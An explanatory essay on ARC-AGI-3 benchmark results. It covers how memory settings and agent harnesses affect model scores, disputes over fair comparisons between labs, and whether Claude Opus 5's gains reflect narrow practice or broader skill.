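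### What a model remembers between moves

A model chooses each action using only its weights and the prompt that the harness sends it. In a long game, the harness therefore determines what information from earlier turns the model can use.

Before GPT-5.6 Sol chooses a move, it writes private reasoning that is separate from its reply. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that ARC Prize's harness discarded this reasoning after every action. The model could still see a record of its moves with brief notes, but not the plans behind them. For example, if it works out on its tenth move that two objects are mirror images, but its reply contains only the next key to press, it has to work this out again on its eleventh. ARC Prize's prompt includes the information that the whole reply will carry over to the next turn, so a model can avoid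 the problem by writing its conclusions there.

The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the history exceeded 175,000 characters. A frame has 64 × 64 = 4,096 cells, so if each cell takes one character, the history could hold at most 42 frames. By move 50, the results of the model's first actions were no longer in the history.

OpenAI turned on two settings to deal with this. Retained reasoning keeps the model's private reasoning in the history, and compaction summarises old material when the history gets too long, instead of deleting it. On the 25 public games, GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, with about a sixth as many tokens written. It produced less reasoning before each action because it no longer had to interpret the game from scratch. OpenAI estimates from official game logs that the average human tester scored 48%.

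The 38.3% is not comparable with Claude Opus 5's 30.2%, although The Decoder compared them and reported that OpenAI's model had come out ahead. OpenAI ran its test itself, on public games. Opus 5's score is for the semi-private games, where GPT-5.6 Sol's official score is 7.8%.

ARC Prize's test of Astra is better evidence because it used the semi-private games. ARC Prize ran the test with the Standard harness, which keeps only the model's own notes, and with a Provider Adapter harness, which preserves the model's reasoning between requests and uses compaction.

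| Astra's reasoning setting | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

More reasoning helped a great deal with the Standard harness but made almost no difference with the other harness. This is probably because Astra used much of its extra reasoning in the Standard harness to recover conclusions it had already reached, or to write better notes. ARC Prize reports only one run for each setting, so differences of about a point may be due to chance.

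Neither retained reasoning nor compaction gives a model any information about a game, so Astra still had to find the rules and goals itself. The scores above 98% are therefore good evidence that it could learn nearly all of these games by playing them. The lower scores reflect how well it could learn them when it also had to decide what to write down.

### What should a score measure?

*ARC-AGI-3*, the paper that introduced the games, explains why the ARC Prize Foundation gives every model the same short prompt and no tools. The Foundation wants its official leaderboard to show how close models are to human-level general intelligence, which it takes to be the ability to handle problems that a system was not designed or trained for. A harness written for these games would contain some of its designer's intelligence. For example, a designer who tells the model to look for a pattern to copy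 has already solved part of cd82, the paint game. The Foundation compares a model given only the short prompt to a person who walks into the test centre without a briefing.

OpenAI replies that a benchmark never measures a model alone, because the score also depends on settings, harness and prompt. It says that it trains its models with their earlier reasoning in the history, and that it uses both settings in ChatGPT and in Codex, its programming agent. If so, the standard set-up was itself a distribution shift, because ARC Prize tested GPT-5.6 Sol without the earlier reasoning that its histories contained in training.

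The comparison with people supports OpenAI on this point, because the testers in San Francisco remembered their thoughts from one move to the next, and a model that loses its thoughts is at a disadvantage. A common set-up still makes it easier to compare models from different companies, provided that it treats them equally. The Decoder describes a dispute over whether this one did, since ARC Prize may have tested OpenAI's model through an older interface that lacked features Anthropic's interface already offered.

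According to The Decoder, Chollet responded that he rules out harnesses built to solve the benchmark or containing knowledge of its format. He accepts general-purpose settings that were not developed for ARC-AGI-3 and that every customer can use. Companies' settings will then differ, but he considers this acceptable if testers clearly report the settings and the cost. ARC Prize has since adopted a policy that allows it to report results from both harnesses, labelled separately, because they measure different things.

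Chollet's distinction is a sensible way to judge independence. A person adapting to a new job also relies on memory and a notebook and still deserves credit for adapting, but would deserve less if they had written instructions for that particular job.

### Perfect scores on the public games

By late summer 2026, several teams had reported scores at or near 100% on the public games. NVIDIA used AVO, an agent system it had first built to speed up programs for its processors. AVO stores what it has learned outside the model's limited context, and a supervisor redirects the agent when it gets stuck. With Claude Opus 5, AVO completed all 183 levels of the 25 public games and scored 100.00.

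In its introduction, NVIDIA presents this as a rise from 30% to 100%, but it later warns that the two figures do not measure how much AVO contributed. The 30% came from different puzzles, the semi-private games, and from a different reasoning setting and test set-up. The table lists results that are easy to confuse.

| Model | Harness | Games | Score | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Standard | Semi-private | 7.8% | OpenAI |
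| GPT-5.6 Sol | Standard | Public | 13.3% | OpenAI |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Retained reasoning and compaction | Public | 38.3% | OpenAI |
| Claude Opus 5 | Standard | Semi-private | 30.2% | ARC Prize |
| Claude Opus 5 | AVO | Public | 100% | NVIDIA |

There is no reliable way to convert scores between the public and semi-private games. The Foundation's paper describes the public games as materially easier, and GPT-5.6 Sol's scores with the Standard harness are consistent with that. However, ARC Prize describes the public games as harder in its current testing policy and expects higher scores on the semi-private ones.

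AVO is also hard to classify using Chollet's distinction. NVIDIA built the agent for other work, but several elements of its interface to the games came from VISTA, an existing harness for ARC-AGI-3. VISTA had also completed all 183 public levels with Opus 5, using 7,542 actions compared with AVO's 6,624.

Strands Agents, which publishes software for building agents, reports 99.95% with Opus 5 and its general-purpose harness on 25 games, the number in the public set. It mentions similar scores for Schema, a specialised harness. Since such different harnesses get nearly full marks with the same model, no single design can explain the result, and much of the ability probably comes from Opus 5. But these teams reported their own scores, and the public games are a weak test. The Foundation released a harness to demonstrate this, which scores 100% by replaying human players' moves. Opus 5 also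 came out four months after the public games, so its training data may have included material about them.

In another case, one model did most of the adapting for another. Bedi (2026), in *100% on the ARC-AGI-3 public set*, reports that GPT-5.6 scored 100.00 on the public games and wrote manuals for other agents. Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash then scored 96.42 using those manuals. Gemini still had to follow them correctly, but GPT-5.6 had already found out how the games worked, so Gemini's score doesn't show that it could have done so itself.

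A model can also build part of its own harness. Karten's *Continual Harness* describes a system that starts without hand-made tools or stored memories. During play, the model saves memories, writes reusable skills and revises its own prompt. The system scores 20.5% on the public games, according to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard*, which lists scores that teams report themselves. A model that works this way is closer to adapting independently than one in a harness that people have tuned, though people still decided to let it edit its prompt and memory. Measuring what the editing added would require the same model's score with those features switched off.

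### Does a harness carry over to new tasks?

Before releasing ARC-AGI-3, the Foundation hired researchers to build harnesses around three of the games, ls20, ft09 and vc33. It then tested the harnesses on the full public set, which the researchers had not seen. A harness from Duke University raised Claude Opus 4.6's score on a variant of the game TR87 from 0% to 97.1%, but on another game, BP35, the model scored 0% with or without it.

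The Decoder describes TR87 as a known game and BP35 as an unfamiliar one, and the Foundation likewise concludes that success on seen games does not carry over to unseen ones. But TR87 is not among the three games that the Foundation names as the basis for the harnesses. If the Duke team did not use it either, the 97.1% was scored on a new game, and the harness transferred to one new game but not to another. Opus 4.6 must have been able to read the grids and enter moves to play TR87 so well. Two games are too few to show how often such a harness transfers.

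In *Language model harnesses can be Compositional Generalizers*, Zhang and colleagues argue that the right kind of harness can itself make a system generalise. An agent's history grows with every step, so a model trained on short histories eventually has to act on a long one unlike anything in its training. They propose dividing the task so that each call to the model resembles those it was trained on, even if the task as a whole is new. They call such calls locally in-distribution.

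Suppose a model has to count the spam in a file of 5,000 messages. In a harness called a Recursive Language Model, or RLM, the file stays outside the prompt. The main model writes a short program that sends 50 messages at a time to another copy of the model for labelling, then adds up the results. A file of 50,000 messages needs the same program and ten times as many calls, but no call is longer or less familiar to the model than before.

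Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen3-30B-A3B, a fairly small open model, with RL on short tasks and tested it on versions 2 to 64 times as long. Without a harness, the model often earned higher rewards in training than the RLM but did poorly on the longer tasks. The RLM learned more slowly but did about as well on long tasks as on short ones. A harness that could only run code also did well when a program could solve the whole task, but did poorly when the task required many separate judgements about text.

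Other experiments changed the subject matter. In one, the system practised finding documents with similar writing styles and then had to find similar mathematics problems. In another, it practised on opinions expressed on Twitter and was tested on errors in transcripts of language models. The RLM transferred best in each case. Its main model could reuse the same plan, while the separate calls dealt with the new content.

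The comparison on the longest tasks favours the harness, because the model without one had to read texts far longer than it was built for. Zhang and colleagues extended its context window to compensate, but this may not have worked well at millions of tokens. Still, their explanation fits the successful runs. The RLM's main programs on new tasks closely resembled successful ones from training, and where the researchers could check answers to the small subtasks, accuracy was similarly high in training and in the test.

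It is hard to say how much of the adapting the model does itself. The researchers gave it a way to store text outside the prompt and to call copies of itself. The model learned through RL how to split up each task, and it still had to recognise when an old plan would work on a new task. But the test tasks had a similar underlying structure, so they don't show what happens when the old plan is wrong.

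### How practice can raise a score

Developers can also have the adaptation happen during training instead of during the test. The Foundation describes how this could work for a benchmark with checkable answers. A developer asks a model to invent and solve puzzles like those in the benchmark, and a program checks the solutions. The developer then trains the model on the reasoning that led to correct solutions and repeats the process, producing up to millions of puzzles.

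For example, imagine a benchmark whose games each combine three mechanics out of a possible 40, such as mirrors, switches and keys. That allows

(40 × 39 × 38) / (3 × 2 × 1) = 9,880

combinations, and a developer could generate practice games for all of them. A private test game would then be new in its details, but the model would have met its combination of rules many times. It could score highly by recognising the combination, with little need to learn during play. A game with a 41st mechanic would be much harder for it. Memorising games has little to do with this, so keeping the test games private offers only limited protection.

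The Foundation believes that something like this happened with ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, whether or not developers intended it. Its evidence is a test of Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think. The model received the puzzles as grids of numbers, and the prompt did not mention ARC or explain which colour each number stood for. In its reasoning, the model still called 3 green and 6 magenta, which is the correct ARC code.

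This is good evidence that Gemini's training data included a fair amount of ARC material, but much weaker evidence that practice explains its score. The public puzzles and programs for displaying them had been on the web for years, so a model could have learned the colours from ordinary pretraining.

ARC Prize has two safeguards against such practice, but neither rules it out. It tests commercial models only from companies with more than $10 million in monthly revenue, reasoning that their customers need models that work on more than a benchmark. It also tracks the gap between public and semi-private scores, because a shrinking gap could mean the semi-private games have leaked or models are overfitted to them. But training on lookalike games might raise both scores without changing the gap.

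### The dispute over Claude Opus 5

Anthropic developed Opus 5 after the format of ARC-AGI-3 became public, and it has not explained why the model scored so much higher than Opus 4.8. The Decoder suggests, without direct evidence, that Anthropic may have had people label useful actions and failed attempts in similar puzzles, or used reinforcement learning to reward exploration.

The main evidence for narrow practice is Witness, Guanghan Ning's private set of puzzle games. Opus 5 improved much less over Opus 4.8 on these games, and it scored lower than Opus 4.8 on a less familiar mix of rules. Ning said this pattern fits training on data from particular genres of game, though the results don't show what data Anthropic used.

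Greg Kamradt, the president of the ARC Prize Foundation, replied that the results do not rule out a broader improvement in reasoning. One bad game might be an isolated setback, and Opus 4.8 had also beaten Opus 5 on some ARC-AGI-3 games despite being far behind overall. He also noted that Opus 5 improved on Witness as a whole. Ning later clarified that these gains were real and fairly broad, but much smaller.

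The difference in size is hard to interpret because ARC-AGI-3 squares a model's efficiency, so halving the number of actions on a level can quadruple that level's score. The same improvement in play might look modest on a benchmark with a different scale.

One reply to the charge of narrow practice is that people also learn genres by practice. Someone who has played many puzzle games will test for movable blocks and locked doors sooner than a beginner. The human testers had never seen the ARC-AGI-3 games, but many had presumably played other video games. Training on games in general should not disqualify a model if the testers' experience doesn't disqualify them.

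If intelligence is efficiency in acquiring skills, as Chollet holds, then the amount of practice matters. A keen player may have tried a few hundred games, while a developer can generate millions to train a model. Human practice also rarely helps with very different tasks, as Gobet and Sala found for video games and similar activities. So if Opus 5 became good at puzzle games through practice, that would be a real skill, but it would be little evidence of how the model handles an unfamiliar task at work.

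### Separating practice from wider skill

If Opus 5's gain came from narrow practice, it should shrink steadily as tests become less like ARC-AGI-3. If the model improved more broadly, it should also do better in games with different formats and mechanics, especially ones no developer could have prepared for. Kamradt has called for detailed results from more unfamiliar tasks, which would test the same thing.

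Epoch AI keeps the game behind its *Mystery Game Puzzles* benchmark secret so that developers can't train for it. The benchmark contains 100 positions from a variant of a well-known game, and the model has to find the single best move in each. High scores would be hard to attribute to targeted practice, though knowledge of the original game could still help. The benchmark also tests single moves rather than learning over the course of a game.

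Developers probably don't target small private tests, because they are unlikely to know about them. In *[SOLVED!] My Text-Based Adventure Benchmark Cracked by Claude Opus 5*, the blogger James describes a text adventure he wrote from scratch to test new models. It has ten rooms, and the player has to collect three keys and use them correctly on the last door. The hardest puzzle involves a crank in one room that rotates another. Opus 5 was the first model to finish the game. This is some evidence of a wider improvement, since the game is played in words and has little in common with coloured grids. But it is only one game, text adventures are an old and well-documented genre, and James had adjusted his harness shortly before Opus 5 succeeded.

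A controlled experiment would be more informative than any of these. A developer could train two copies of a model identically, except that only one practises on interactive puzzles, then test both on private games that are progressively less like those puzzles. The copies would both use the same general-purpose harness, so that differences in memory didn't affect the comparison. If the copy without puzzle practice did nearly as well on all the games, the gain would have to come from something broader. If the practised copy was ahead only on games with familiar mechanics, Ning's first interpretation would be right. Only the developer of a closed model can run this experiment on it, because the experiment requires control of the training data.
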